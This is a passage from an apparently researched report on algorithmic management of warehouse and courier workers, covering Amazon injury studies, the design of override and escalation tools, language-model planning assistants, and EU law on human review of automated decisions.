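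The second study, Project Elderwand, found that people who pick items in robotic warehouses had a higher risk of back injury the more items they picked. The team calculated how many repetitions a worker could do before the risk became too high, and proposed a way to keep workers below that number. According to the committee, Amazon considered the effect on customers and did not adopt the proposal.

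Amazon said the report was factually wrong and relied on outdated documents and unverifiable anecdotes. It said a second team had reviewed Project Soteria and judged its findings invalid. It also pointed to a judge in Washington State who had rejected the state's claim that Amazon's pace of work was dangerous.

The objection to Soteria has some merit because Amazon also changed how closely people worked together and how many were on shift during the pandemic, so the pause in discipline may not explain the whole fall in injuries. Elderwand's finding is easier to believe, even without a perfect study, because repeated lifting is a well-known cause of back injury. Amazon could settle much of the argument by suspending discipline for low speed at randomly chosen warehouses and publishing the injury rates.

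The two sides also use different injury figures. The committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that its workers were nearly twice as likely to get hurt as those at other companies' warehouses. The committee's two figures are compatible because Amazon is large enough to raise the industry average. If it accounted for half of all hours worked, for example, a rate 30% above the average would be about 1.9 times the rate elsewhere.

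Amazon replied that its rate of recordable injuries in the United States fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023, and its rate of injuries that caused at least a day of missed work fell by 75%. A company's injury rate can fall and still be high for its industry. The fall in injuries causing missed work may partly reflect giving injured people lighter duties instead of sending them home.

Both sides rely on Amazon's own injury records. SHRM reports that OSHA cited the company for 14 record-keeping violations at six warehouses, with proposed fines of $29,000. Amazon acknowledged that there may have been small administrative errors but said it was confident in its numbers. Fourteen violations are too few to show that the totals are badly wrong, but missing records would make the warehouses look safer than they are.

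In the same month as the Senate report, Amazon settled several federal cases about strain injuries. It paid $145,000 and agreed to take measures to prevent such injuries across its US warehouses. Company-wide measures, such as lower shelves or limits on repetitions, protect workers who would be afraid to ask for a slower pace. Several US states have also passed laws on warehouse quotas.

### Who takes the blame

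The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a situation in which the nearest person takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. She argues that the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

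The 2023 storm is a useful test because the people who could see the danger could not call off the deliveries as easily as others could. The table follows Ervin's account, which Amazon disputes.

| | Could they see the danger? | Could they stop the deliveries? | What happened to them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Yes, on the road | Only by refusing, at some risk to their jobs | Lost their work for Amazon when Ervin's contract ended |
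| Ervin | Yes, he filmed the closed roads | In principle, but at the risk of his contract | Lost the contract a few months later |
| Warehouse manager | Yes, from Ervin's videos | Perhaps, but he deferred to Central Ops | No reported consequence |
| Central Ops | Unclear | Yes | No reported consequence |

This only partly fits Elish's idea. Eidelson reports no injuries from the storm, so there was no accident to blame on anyone. Amazon says it ended Ervin's contract for repeated safety violations, including vehicles with faulty brakes, but he calls it retaliation. It is also unclear whether software played any part in the order. "Central Ops" may have been a group of people applying a rule, though it was as hard for Ervin to query as an algorithm.

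If a van had slid off a closed road, Ervin would probably have been blamed. Eidelson writes that the contracting arrangement helps shield Amazon from liability for road accidents. Amazon could have said that Ervin had full control and chose to send the van, and Ervin would have had to prove that he had no real choice.

A federal labour case might have clarified how far Amazon was responsible for these drivers. Government lawyers argued that Amazon controlled the drivers' work closely enough to be their joint employer with Ervin. But in April 2026 the lawyers proposed a settlement under which Amazon would give the former drivers two weeks' pay, admit no wrongdoing and not count as a joint employer. A judge approved it in May, and the Teamsters union sought to appeal. The case was about union rights rather than the storm, so a ruling would not have decided who was liable for a crash.

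The Edwardsville messages are closer to what Elish describes, because Amazon publicly blamed the dispatcher. The dispatcher threatened the driver's job and deserves some of the blame. But Amazon had built a delivery network in which a contractor's dispatcher had to make that decision during a tornado. It is also fair to ask what training and instructions the dispatcher had.

Safety regulators often hold the company responsible instead. After Gruesbeck's death, Indiana cited Amazon for failing to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards. The fine was only $7,000, the state maximum, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *After 20-year-old Amazon employee dies at work, Indiana issues $7,000 fine*. Where several companies share a building, regulators may cite the contractors. In 2014, after a temporary worker died at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, OSHA cited five companies, including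 Genco, the contractor that ran the building, according to Fortune's *Federal regulators cite contractors after worker's death in Amazon warehouse* (2014).

Companies could make responsibility clearer before an accident by requiring any manager who overrules a driver's or contractor's report of danger to record their own name and a reason. Under such a rule, the Palmdale manager might have found someone at Central Ops for Ervin to talk to, rather than put his own name to the order.

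## How query, override and escalation tools are built, and how well they work

Whether a worker can correct a bad instruction often depends on small design choices, such as where her report goes and whether the time she spends reporting counts against her. Manuals for commercial warehouse systems explain what each button does, but not how often people use it or what happens afterwards. Researchers have more thoroughly tested tools that answer planners' questions, though mostly outside warehouses.

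### Tools on the warehouse floor

The waits in this table are rough orders of magnitude, because practice varies between sites.

| Tool | What it records | Usual wait | Who answers | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception button on a scanner | Worker, item, location, time and type of problem | Seconds | Usually software, which assigns another task | Nobody fixes the problem, so the next picker meets it too |
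| Reason code | The worker's stated reason for a change | Seconds | Often nobody, unless someone reviews the codes | Workers enter whichever code is quickest or safest |
| Supervisor approval | The request, the answer and who gave it | Minutes on the floor, up to a day for a staffing plan | A supervisor or regional manager | The supervisor is busy, or approves everything |
| Limit on changes | Old and new values | None below the limit | Software | People split a large change into several small ones |
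| Line-stop cord or button | Station, time and length of the stop | Seconds to call for help, minutes to restart | A team leader or technician | People avoid it because managers dislike stoppages |
| Remote assistance | Camera images, the operator's instruction and the result | From under a minute to several minutes | An operator at a screen | Many robots need help at once |

Workers use an exception button to report a problem and a reason code to explain why they departed from the system's instruction. The scanner can fill in the time and place, so the worker only has to add what the system can't detect. Codes are useful only if they are true, and delivery agents in India chose false ones because they could be reprimanded for entering the true ones. A warehouse could check a few dozen coded cases on the floor each week to see whether the codes match what happened.

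Amazon lets staff at more than 100 North American sorting centres override the figures it uses to plan staffing. AWS, the company's cloud-computing business, describes a platform called ALAP. Every Monday, it calculates 31 figures for each site, such as attendance and packages handled per hour, for the next 13 weeks. On Tuesday, site staff can replace figures they disagree with, after seeing the projected effect. The platform automatically approves changes below a threshold and sends larger ones to a regional manager, who decides on Wednesday. On Thursday, analysts publish the figures, and other software uses them to calculate how many people each site needs.

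ALAP logs who made each change and when, the old and new values, and a reason code. Previously, people agreed overrides on video calls and nobody tracked them systematically. Analysts can also run a trial plan that includes changes still awaiting approval, which makes the one-day wait less of a problem. Site staff correct the inputs and let the software recalculate the plan, much as the car-parts merchants did in the experiment where their changes raised profit.

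AWS reports that this planning now takes each analyst 3 to 4 hours a week instead of more than 10. It also claims better accuracy, but gives no figures for accuracy, the number of overrides or the share of overrides that managers approve.

If the approval limit applies to each figure separately, several changes can together exceed it without needing approval. Suppose the limit is 5%, and a site manager who wants spare workers lowers both expected attendance and expected packages per hour by 4%. Neither change needs approval, but together they raise the number of people scheduled by about 8.5%, because 1/(0.96 × 0.96) is about 1.085. If the 5% limit applied to the change in total staffing, the manager would need approval.

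A company can limit how many times a worker may override the system per shift. This encourages workers to save overrides for the clearest cases, but a picker who has used up her allowance may be unable to change her route when an aisle is blocked. The company can avoid this problem by blocking only the kind of override that usually goes wrong, as Özdemir and Tenhiälä proposed for stock orders. Reports of danger should not count towards any limit.

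The line-stop cord comes from car manufacturing. On Toyota's assembly lines, pulling the cord calls a team leader, and the line stops only if the leader can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation. The cord is therefore escalation with a deadline, whereas an emergency stop ends dangerous movement immediately.

Managers will notice that a two-minute stop on a packing line with 30 people loses an hour of labour, but they may miss the errors it prevented. If a machine is printing wrong addresses on 40 packages a minute, stopping the line after two minutes instead of ten keeps 320 packages from being sent to the wrong address.

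A cord also needs someone competent to respond when it is pulled. IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026) relays Business Insider's account of a process assistant at Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, who watches the machines and sends colleagues to stopped equipment and stuck packages. She had two weeks of intensive training and then shadowed colleagues, while the jam breaker near Pittsburgh had only watched videos.

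In remote assistance, a robot that can't finish a task, such as gripping a crumpled bag, sends images to an operator at a screen. The operator might mark where to grip, approve a path or ask somebody on the floor to clear an obstruction. The wait depends on how many operators there are. Suppose 200 robots each need help about once every four hours, and each case takes one minute on average. A single operator would be busy 83% of the time and, in the simplest queueing model, five robots would be out of action on average, each for about six minutes. A second operator would cut each stoppage to about 1.2 minutes.

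The model assumes that robots get stuck independently, but a weak wireless signal or a batch of shiny packaging can stop dozens at once. The operator sees only what the cameras show, so people on the floor need a way to prevent a restart.

### A picker at an empty location

Suppose the stock record shows six phone chargers in a bin, but a picker finds it empty. Searching, reporting the problem and walking to another bin take three minutes. She normally picks 200 units an hour, so she picks ten fewer because of the delay.

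In a good design, she scans the shelf label and presses "Location empty". The software directs her to another bin, stops sending people to the first, and assigns a stock checker to count the stock there and correct the record. It also leaves the three minutes out of her rate. Waiting for the count is safer than setting the stock to zero based on her report, because the chargers may have slipped behind a carton, and a mistaken zero would take six of them off sale.

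In a bad design, the picker presses "Skip". The software gives her the next item, but the record still shows six chargers and the lost time counts against her. The software might then send seven more pickers to the bin before the next routine count.

| | Report leads to a correction | Skip changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Her recorded rate for that hour | 200 | 190 |
| Pickers sent to the empty bin | 1 | 8 |
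| Picking time lost | 3 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Extra counting time | 2 minutes | None |
| Units not picked | 10 | 80 |

Under the second design, a picker who finds four empty bins in an hour would have a recorded rate of 160 and might have to explain it to a manager. If the warehouse also offers a full report that takes 20 seconds longer than skipping, filing it lowers her count by about one more unit and gains her nothing herself. Few pickers will file one, and the company may conclude that its stock records are accurate.

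The first design has a weakness too, because a picker could report full bins as empty to get a rest. The counts would reveal this. The company can therefore excuse the time automatically, up to a few minutes, and question only people whose reports are repeatedly wrong.

Correcting an inventory record and excusing the time a picker lost to the error are separate features, and a warehouse may have only one of them. If it only excuses the time, it treats the first picker fairly but keeps sending others to the same bin. A warehouse that only corrects the record relies on workers to report errors even though the lost time counts against them.

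### Asking about a plan in ordinary language

Explaining to a planner why the software chose one supplier over another is harder, because that choice may depend on thousands of other choices. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) describes OptiGuide, a Microsoft tool for answering such questions. It combines a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, with a *solver*, a program that finds the best plan within a set of constraints.

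Their example is a coffee company with three suppliers, two roasteries and three shops. The solver minimises the total cost of buying, roasting and shipping, while meeting each shop's demand and staying within each supplier's capacity. A planner asks what would happen if the company prohibited shipments from supplier 1 to roastery 2.

1. OptiGuide gives the language model the question, along with examples of earlier questions and the code that answered them.
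2. The language model writes code that adds the constraint *x*₁₂ = 0 to the original problem.
3. A safeguard checks the code and asks for a correction if it fails to run.
4. The solver finds the cheapest plan that satisfies the new constraint.
5. The language model describes the new plan in English and compares its cost with the old one.

The same method can answer some "why" questions. If the best plan without the shipments would cost $900 more, that explains why they were included. Banning shipments adds a constraint, which can never make the best plan cheaper, so a negative figure would mean there was an error. But if the code bans the wrong supplier, the answer may still look reasonable. Li and colleagues found code that ran smoothly but was completely wrong.

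With GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, OptiGuide averaged 93% accuracy on five test problems when its examples resembled the question. Accuracy was at most 84% with examples of other kinds of questions, and 59% with no examples. A set of related questions, usually 10 to 30, counted as correct only if the model answered every one correctly.

Newer models are far more capable, but they can't remove ambiguity from a question. A planner who asks to receive a shipment "fifteen days earlier" might mean earlier than today, the planned date or the deadline, so the tool has to prompt her to specify which.

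Microsoft used OptiGuide to plan deliveries of servers to its data centres. Answering a single what-if question had previously taken more than three operators and an engineer. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) reports that with the tool, planners got answers in minutes instead of days and spent an estimated 23% less time investigating these plans. Accuracy was around 90%, so a planner who asks 20 questions a week would get about two wrong answers and might not know which ones. Microsoft limited the tool to the most common questions and showed planners which types it supported.

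### Newer planning assistants

*Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant at the Chinese retailer JD.com. A planner can ask for next month's sales plan for a department, and the assistant divides the request into steps, retrieves the data and writes code to analyse them. Weekly time spent processing and analysing data fell by about 40%. The share of plans within 5% of the outcome rose by 22%, and the stock fulfilment rate rose by 2–3%. These figures are comparisons with earlier performance, so other changes at JD.com may have contributed. They also don't measure how often planners challenged a plan or caught a mistake.

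A planner may not know what she wants until she sees a draft. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) tested this in *Let's Have a Conversation* with nearly 3,500 simulated conversations about school start times. An AI assistant found the best schedule 65% of the time in a conversation, but only 17% of the time in a single exchange, even when the user tried to give all the relevant information at once. Assistants designed for the task found better schedules in fewer exchanges than general chatbots, although the gap narrowed as the models improved. The users were language models playing principals and parents, and real planners may be less patient or less consistent.

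The result suggests that a tool for challenging a plan should allow several rounds of objections. A planner might reject a delivery schedule because it overloads one dock, then find that the revised schedule requires a night shift.

The assistant may also need to question the operator. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) is a benchmark in which a planning assistant starts with incomplete information and an operator knows facts about the day's conditions. It pairs each fact that would change the best plan with a similar one that would not. For a warehouse, these might be the closure of a dock that the plan uses and the closure of one that it doesn't. The researchers tested an assistant with 19 human operators as well as simulated ones, and they conclude that an assistant can collect many facts without asking useful questions. On a busy floor, asking about every dock would waste the operator's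 time.

A planner's change can make the problem impossible to solve, for example by promising more stock than the suppliers can send. *OptiRepair* (2026) tested 22 general-purpose models on repairing supply-chain problems of this kind. On average they repaired 27.6% of the problems, compared with 97.2% for models trained for the task. About a quarter of the workable repairs still broke basic principles of supply-chain management, such as keeping small changes in demand from causing ever larger swings in orders further up the chain. Somebody who understands the operation therefore needs to check a repaired plan, even if the solver accepts it.

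Showing where each part of a plan came from might make that check easier. *COOPA* (2026) presents a tool that links each part of its mathematical model to the planner's words and reports a confidence level. The paper does not test whether this helps people find errors.

### Fluent explanations and true ones

An explanation can be clear and relevant but false. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software that plans university courses. The researchers asked a language model why the plan did not put a programming course in semester 3. The model answered that this would break the prerequisites for other courses, but semester 3 was allowed and would have been just as good. The model had accepted the assumption in the question that there must be a reason.

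A picker who asks why she has to visit aisle 9 before aisle 4 could get an equally convincing answer whether that route is shorter or the two routes are the same length and the software returned one of them. In the second case, she would follow the route for no reason, even if the other order would let her put the heavy cartons at the bottom.

To avoid this, Lera-Leri and colleagues have the solver look for a plan that meets three conditions:

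- it satisfies all the original constraints
- it includes the user's alternative
- its cost is no higher than that of the original plan.

If such a plan exists, the alternative is as good, and the software should report this. If not, the solver finds a minimal set of conflicting constraints, meaning that removing any one of them would end the conflict. A language model then writes the explanation using those constraints.

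For the course planner, the language model's explanations mentioned 84% of the relevant constraints when it received a list of them and a map of how they were connected, and 64% when it received only the list. For project schedules, the figures were 85% and 69%. The model started from the solver's true reasons in both cases, so the test measured how complete the explanations were, not how often a chatbot invents a reason. The fuller explanations were no harder to read than the others, but by a standard readability formula they still required about 21 years of education for the courses and 16 for the projects. A picker using a scanner needs one short sentence, with the rest available if she asks.

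In a user study in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), participants who questioned a plan through a language model found the explanations more helpful than those who used fixed templates did, though such ratings don't show whether an explanation is true. They asked about 11 questions on average, compared with 23 for the template group, but the software turned these into about 42 checks of the plan. Participants who asked more questions tended to reach better plans, perhaps because the answers helped or because careful people ask more questions.

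An explanation can also describe the software's reasoning accurately even though the data behind it is wrong. The solver may choose a bin because it is the nearest one with stock according to the inventory records, when the bin is actually empty. The method of Lera-Leri and colleagues needs explicit constraints, so it can't explain a neural network's demand forecast in the same way.

### Assistants for warehouse managers

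Amazon has announced a similar assistant for its own managers, called Project Eluna. Amazon says it combines past and current data from a building, predicts bottlenecks and recommends what to do. A manager can ask where to move people to avoid a bottleneck, instead of checking dozens of screens. Amazon planned to pilot it at a Tennessee warehouse during the 2025 holiday season, starting with package sorting. In February 2026, Amazon added a note to the announcement that it had stopped using Blue Jay, a robot announced alongside Eluna, but the note doesn't mention Eluna.

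The announcement gives no results. To judge the pilot, Amazon would need to know how often the predicted bottlenecks occurred, how often managers rejected the advice and what happened when they did. It also doesn't specify whether managers can ask why Eluna recommends a move or only what to do next. Managers who distrusted Full Facility Load Balancing needed to know why, for example whether the software had forecast that a fall in package volume would last.

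Amazon also sells a planning assistant, Amazon Connect Decisions, to other companies. It launched on 28 April 2026 (AWS, 2026). AWS's *Adaptive Intelligence* says the assistant learns when staff override its recommendations or adjust its forecasts, and Amazon says it applies a planner's stated reason to later decisions. An AWS vice-president told Supply Chain Dive that the assistant learns from one planner's action and "spreads [it] to everyone".

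This could save colleagues from correcting the same error repeatedly, but it could also spread mistakes. The supermarket employees who cut orders after a product ran out had a plausible reason, since recent sales looked low. An assistant that learned from them might cut orders in every store. A company should check how an override turned out before applying it elsewhere, and let planners see and withdraw the rules the software derives from their decisions.

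### Systems that workers can contest

Most of these tools are for people who manage the work. A *contestable* system also gives the people it affects a practical way to have a decision changed. *Human-Centered Governance of Algorithmic Management in 3PL Warehousing* (Mizrak and Akkartal, 2026) argues that a warehouse should specify who may challenge a decision, under what conditions, with what evidence and with what remedy. It also recommends override thresholds, an escalation route and auditable logs. A dashboard that shows a worker her rate is not enough if she can't find out how the company set her target or get a measurement error corrected.

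Researchers studied contract warehouses, which store and ship goods for other companies. They surveyed 380 employees of three such companies in Türkiye about fairness, workload, trust and resistance to algorithmic management. They then asked seven experts to assess five packages of measures for three situations: a peak season, a labour shortage and an audit. A package that combined explanations of targets, protection from overwork and some freedom in daily tasks was the strongest overall, but a basic package of documentation and notices ranked first for a labour shortage.

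No warehouse tried the packages, so the ranking is a proposal based on expert opinion. The evidence for each situation is also thin. All seven experts reviewed the overall approach, but each assessed only one situation in detail, leaving two each for the labour shortage and the audit. The survey can show what employees think of the systems they work under, but not whether a new appeals process would reduce mistakes, injuries or resignations. Basic notices might rank first in a labour shortage because they are easy to introduce, even if they do little for a worker with a wrong record.

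The company could feasibly test an appeals process by introducing it at randomly chosen sites and comparing how many records each site corrects, how long corrections take and how many people leave.

### What a firm should measure

A firm can judge its own tools with four basic measures, separately for each kind of decision.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Overrides divided by decisions that people could have overridden | A low rate may mean good software or frightened staff |
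| Share upheld | Challenges accepted, divided by challenges made | A manager may approve everything, or reject good challenges |
| Response time | The median, and the time by which 90% have an answer | An average can hide a few people who wait all day |
| Penalties after use | Warnings in the following month, for people who used the tool and for similar people who did not | Slower workers may also report more problems |

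The share upheld is more informative if somebody other than the original decision-maker checks a sample, including some decisions that nobody challenged.

Empty-bin reports are a good place to start, because a stock count quickly shows whether the picker was right. Suppose the system sends pickers to 400 empty bins in a month. They report 300, and counts after skipped picks reveal the other 100. They also wrongly report 20 of the 100,000 stocked bins they visit. They therefore catch 75% of the errors and wrongly challenge 0.02% of the correct instructions, a ratio of 3,750. Pickers visit 250 stocked bins for every empty one. If a correct report does as much good as a wrong one does harm, the ratio needs to exceed only 250, so these reports are well worth having.

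The firm should then find out why pickers skipped the other 100 bins without reporting them. If 6% of pickers who report empty bins get a low-rate warning the next month, compared with 3% of those who skip them, the firm should check whether time spent reporting still lowers pickers' rates.

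## European law on human review of automated decisions

European Union law requires human review of some automated decisions about workers. By contrast, employers that let pickers report an empty bin or query a route usually do so by choice and can withdraw the option. The main rule is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. Two newer laws add duties for companies that organise work through apps and for employers that use certain AI systems.

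### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Closing a courier's account qualifies because it ends her contract and her income, but sending a picker to a particular aisle almost certainly doesn't.

A company may still automate such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

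Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if a person really makes the decision. Human involvement may not be merely symbolic (Zwenne, 2022, lecture slides), so an employee who approves everything, the loophole Green described, is not enough. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A manager who approves 200 recommended warnings in an hour has 18 seconds for each, hardly enough to read the worker's explanation.

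In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automatically calculated score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a productivity score that nearly always leads to dismissal might count as the decision, even if a manager signs the dismissal letter.

### What the Amsterdam court wanted to see

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that software only detected possible fraud, which a specialised team then investigated. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. The appeal court disagreed, finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic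 act" and that the decisions were therefore solely automated, according to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers.

According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber said its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated every case, but nobody had contacted the drivers or heard their side. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team talked to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent. Uber also treated the closures as final, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

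So a company has to show what its reviewers did, not just say that people were involved. It could log what each reviewer looked at and how often they cleared a driver the software had flagged. If reviewers cleared none of 1,000 flagged drivers, either every flag was correct or nobody was really checking. The company could find out which by adding drivers it knew to be innocent to the flagged cases and seeing whether reviewers cleared them.

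In ruling for the drivers, the appeal court rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold information needed to explain the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by the union behind the case, reports that Uber responded only with more information about its human review. Six months after the ruling, the drivers still had no meaningful account of the factors and logic the software had used, and a judge imposed the penalty.

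These are ride-hailing cases, and a Dutch ruling does not bind courts in other countries. But Article 22 does not distinguish between carrying passengers and parcels. The test depends on how the decision affects the person and what the reviewer did, and a courier who loses her account loses her income just as an Uber driver does. The test could also apply inside a warehouse. If an EU employer copied the British retailer where managers had to forward the system's emails about underperformance, a manager who could only forward them would look much like Uber's reviewers.

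### Couriers and the Foodinho decision

Italy's data protection authority has applied Article 22 directly to couriers. According to its decision (Garante Privacy, 2024), its inquiry into Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, followed press reports that a rider's account had been disconnected. The rider, Sebastian Galassi, had died after a road accident in Florence on 1 October 2022 while making a delivery. The automatic message closing his account was sent after his death, and a human reviewer would presumably have stopped it.

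In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho €5 million. It found that the company scored riders and assigned orders automatically without proper measures to let riders obtain human intervention, give their view or contest the result. It also prohibited further use of riders' facial-recognition data.

The authority had already fined the company in 2021, in a case that *Litigating the Algorithmic Boss in the EU* (Gaudio, 2024) cites as a stark example of unlawful use of workers' data. A second fine three years later suggests that the first did not change the company's practices enough.

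### Amazon's scanners in France

Article 22 of the GDPR is about who makes a decision. Other parts limit the data an employer may collect and keep, and the most important warehouse case so far is about those limits.

CNIL, the French data protection authority, inspected Amazon's French logistics company in November 2019 and fined it €32 million on 27 December 2023. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) objects to three indicators that Amazon calculated from workers' scanners. One flagged an item stored less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, on the theory that working this fast leads to mistakes. The other two measured how long a scanner was inactive. CNIL accepted that Amazon needed to follow its stock and workers closely, but thought the company already had enough real-time data to do so. It also objected that workers might have to justify even a very short pause.

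On 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, overturned part of the decision and cut the fine to €15 million.

| CNIL's finding | Result in the Council of State |
|---|---|
| The "stow machine gun" indicator, for items scanned within 1.25 seconds of each other, is unlawful | Overturned |
| The "idle time" indicator, for scanners inactive for ten minutes or more, is unlawful | Overturned |
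| The "latency under ten minutes" indicator, for interruptions of one to ten minutes, is unlawful | Overturned |
| Keeping all the indicators for every worker for 31 days is excessive | Upheld |
| Amazon did not properly inform temporary workers before April 2020 | Stood, as Amazon did not contest it |
| Amazon gave inadequate notice of video surveillance | Stood, as Amazon did not contest it |
| Access to the video software was not secure enough | Stood, as Amazon did not contest it |

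The court decided that the indicators did not exceed what Amazon's legitimate interests required, and did not excessively infringe workers' privacy or their right to healthy and safe conditions, according to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026). PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* adds that the court reasoned that the speed indicator was meant to catch storage errors and did not set a work pace. The idle-time indicator appeared only after more than ten consecutive minutes of inactivity during certain tasks, and did not govern workers' legal breaks.

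CNIL describes the third indicator as covering interruptions of one to ten minutes during a task, while PPC Land reports that the court understood it to cover the time immediately before and after scheduled breaks. The indicator would be much less intrusive on the court's reading, which may partly explain why the court disagreed with CNIL.

The ruling therefore does not permit every kind of idle-time monitoring. A French employer that flagged every idle period longer than a few minutes, a practice American Amazon workers have described, could not rely on the court's point about the ten-minute threshold.

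Amazon lost on data storage because it could not show why it needed every indicator for 31 days. CNIL had suggested that real-time data and totals for each worker, such as weekly totals, would be enough to manage and assess people. This protects privacy, but it could make a bad assessment harder to contest. Suppose a packer handles 200 units an hour in a 35-hour week but loses two hours to a broken conveyor. Her weekly average falls to about 189, but the average doesn't show that she worked normally for the other 33 hours. An employer could protect privacy and still let workers contest assessments by telling them about any problem in their detailed records, then deleting those records quickly unless a worker disputes them.

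CNIL's findings also did not settle whether a manager's review of a scanner warning would satisfy Article 22. BCLP's *Employee monitoring lessons from CNIL's EUR 32M fine against Amazon France Logistique* says that managers saw the indicators in real time, but the findings concerned how data was collected, stored and secured, and the information given about it.

### Managers' notes at Passo Corese

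People can also misuse information they collect themselves. On 24 February 2026 Italy's privacy regulator ordered Amazon to stop using certain data on more than 1,800 workers at its warehouse in Passo Corese, north-east of Rome. Managers had interviewed workers returning from an absence and recorded what they learned on a platform linked to the attendance system. LaPresse's *Privacy regulator asks Amazon to stop profiling workers* (2026) reports that the notes named conditions such as a herniated disc and recorded who had taken part in strikes.

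The order against Amazon from Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, quotes notes on sciatica, pneumonia and a toe broken in the shower. According to *Italy’s Data Protection Authority orders Amazon to stop record-keeping* (2026), a summary by Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), numerous managers could read the notes, and Amazon kept them for up to ten years after a worker left.

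Italian law bans employers from processing information that is irrelevant to a worker's professional aptitude. Il Sole 24 Ore (2026) reports that the Italian watchdog's order against an Amazon logistics unit also covered four cameras near toilets and break areas, and any other Amazon logistics centre in Italy that used the platform similarly. Amazon told Reuters that it was examining the measure with the utmost attention (*Italy watchdog bans Amazon logistics unit from using staff personal data*, 2026).

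The case complicates the argument for human review. A manager who knows that a worker has a bad back can excuse a slow week, but software that has only her scan data cannot. If the manager writes down the diagnosis, however, colleagues who have never met her may read it years later and hold it against her. The manager could instead record only that the absence or slow week had an accepted reason. A worker with a chronic bowel condition would still have to explain long toilet breaks, but the medical details would not be kept on file.

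### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive closes some of the gaps in Article 22 for people who get their work through a digital platform. It applies when a company organises individuals' paid work at a customer's request, at least partly online, and uses automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them. It will often cover parcel and food couriers who get orders through an app, but generally not ordinary warehouse employees with scanners, even if the software is similar.

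The EU Platform Work Directive's rules on human oversight and review cover self-employed people as well as employees, which matters for couriers because platforms often classify them as independent contractors.

Under the directive, only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or end someone's account, or make any other decision that does equivalent harm, though software may recommend such a decision. The platform must also give written reasons for the decision no later than the day it takes effect.

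The right to an explanation is broader because it covers decisions that an automated system supported as well as those it made, so a platform can't avoid it by having a person make the final decision. The courier can discuss the decision with a contact person who has the competence and authority to do so. She can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to give a precise, reasoned reply. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate her.

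These rules would address several complaints from American Amazon Flex drivers, one of whom received an email that left out which standard he had failed to meet. But two weeks is a long time for a courier who can't work during the review, and a mistaken ten-day suspension may cost her a third of a month's earnings.

Platforms also have to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions on workers at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of rights, the platform has to act, for example by changing the system or ceasing to use it. The staff who oversee the systems need the training and authority to override them, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Without this protection, a reviewer who reinstates too many couriers might worry about her own job.

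Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, a courier generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. Courts should still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. The courier also keeps her rights under the GDPR, which applies without any national law. The European Commission can take a late government to court, but this does little for a courier who loses her account in the meantime.

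### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers ordinary employees as well as platform workers. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to decide on promotion or dismissal, to monitor and evaluate workers, or to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits.

The company that develops a high-risk system has to design it so that a person can understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it safely. The employer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and tell workers and their representatives about the system before introducing it. The Act also requires a design that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias, although Green's survey suggests that awareness alone may not reduce it much.

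The EU has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, warehouse employees in the EU have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national labour law.

CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) says the French government has chosen CNIL to supervise high-risk AI in employment, subject to Parliament's approval. CNIL's AI department had six people when the report came out in May 2026, and CNIL's president said it would need more. With so few staff, CNIL could hardly inspect many warehouses, so compliance would depend largely on employers following the rules without being inspected.

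Some warehouse software will remain outside the Act, which does not count a program as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote. That probably excludes a simple count of units per hour or a fixed S-shaped route. The rule on task allocation also may not cover software that treats all workers as interchangeable, as managers said Amazon's staffing tools did with Henry and Henrietta. It would cover those tools if Amazon added each worker's performance record to match people to jobs better.

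### Decisions too small to contest

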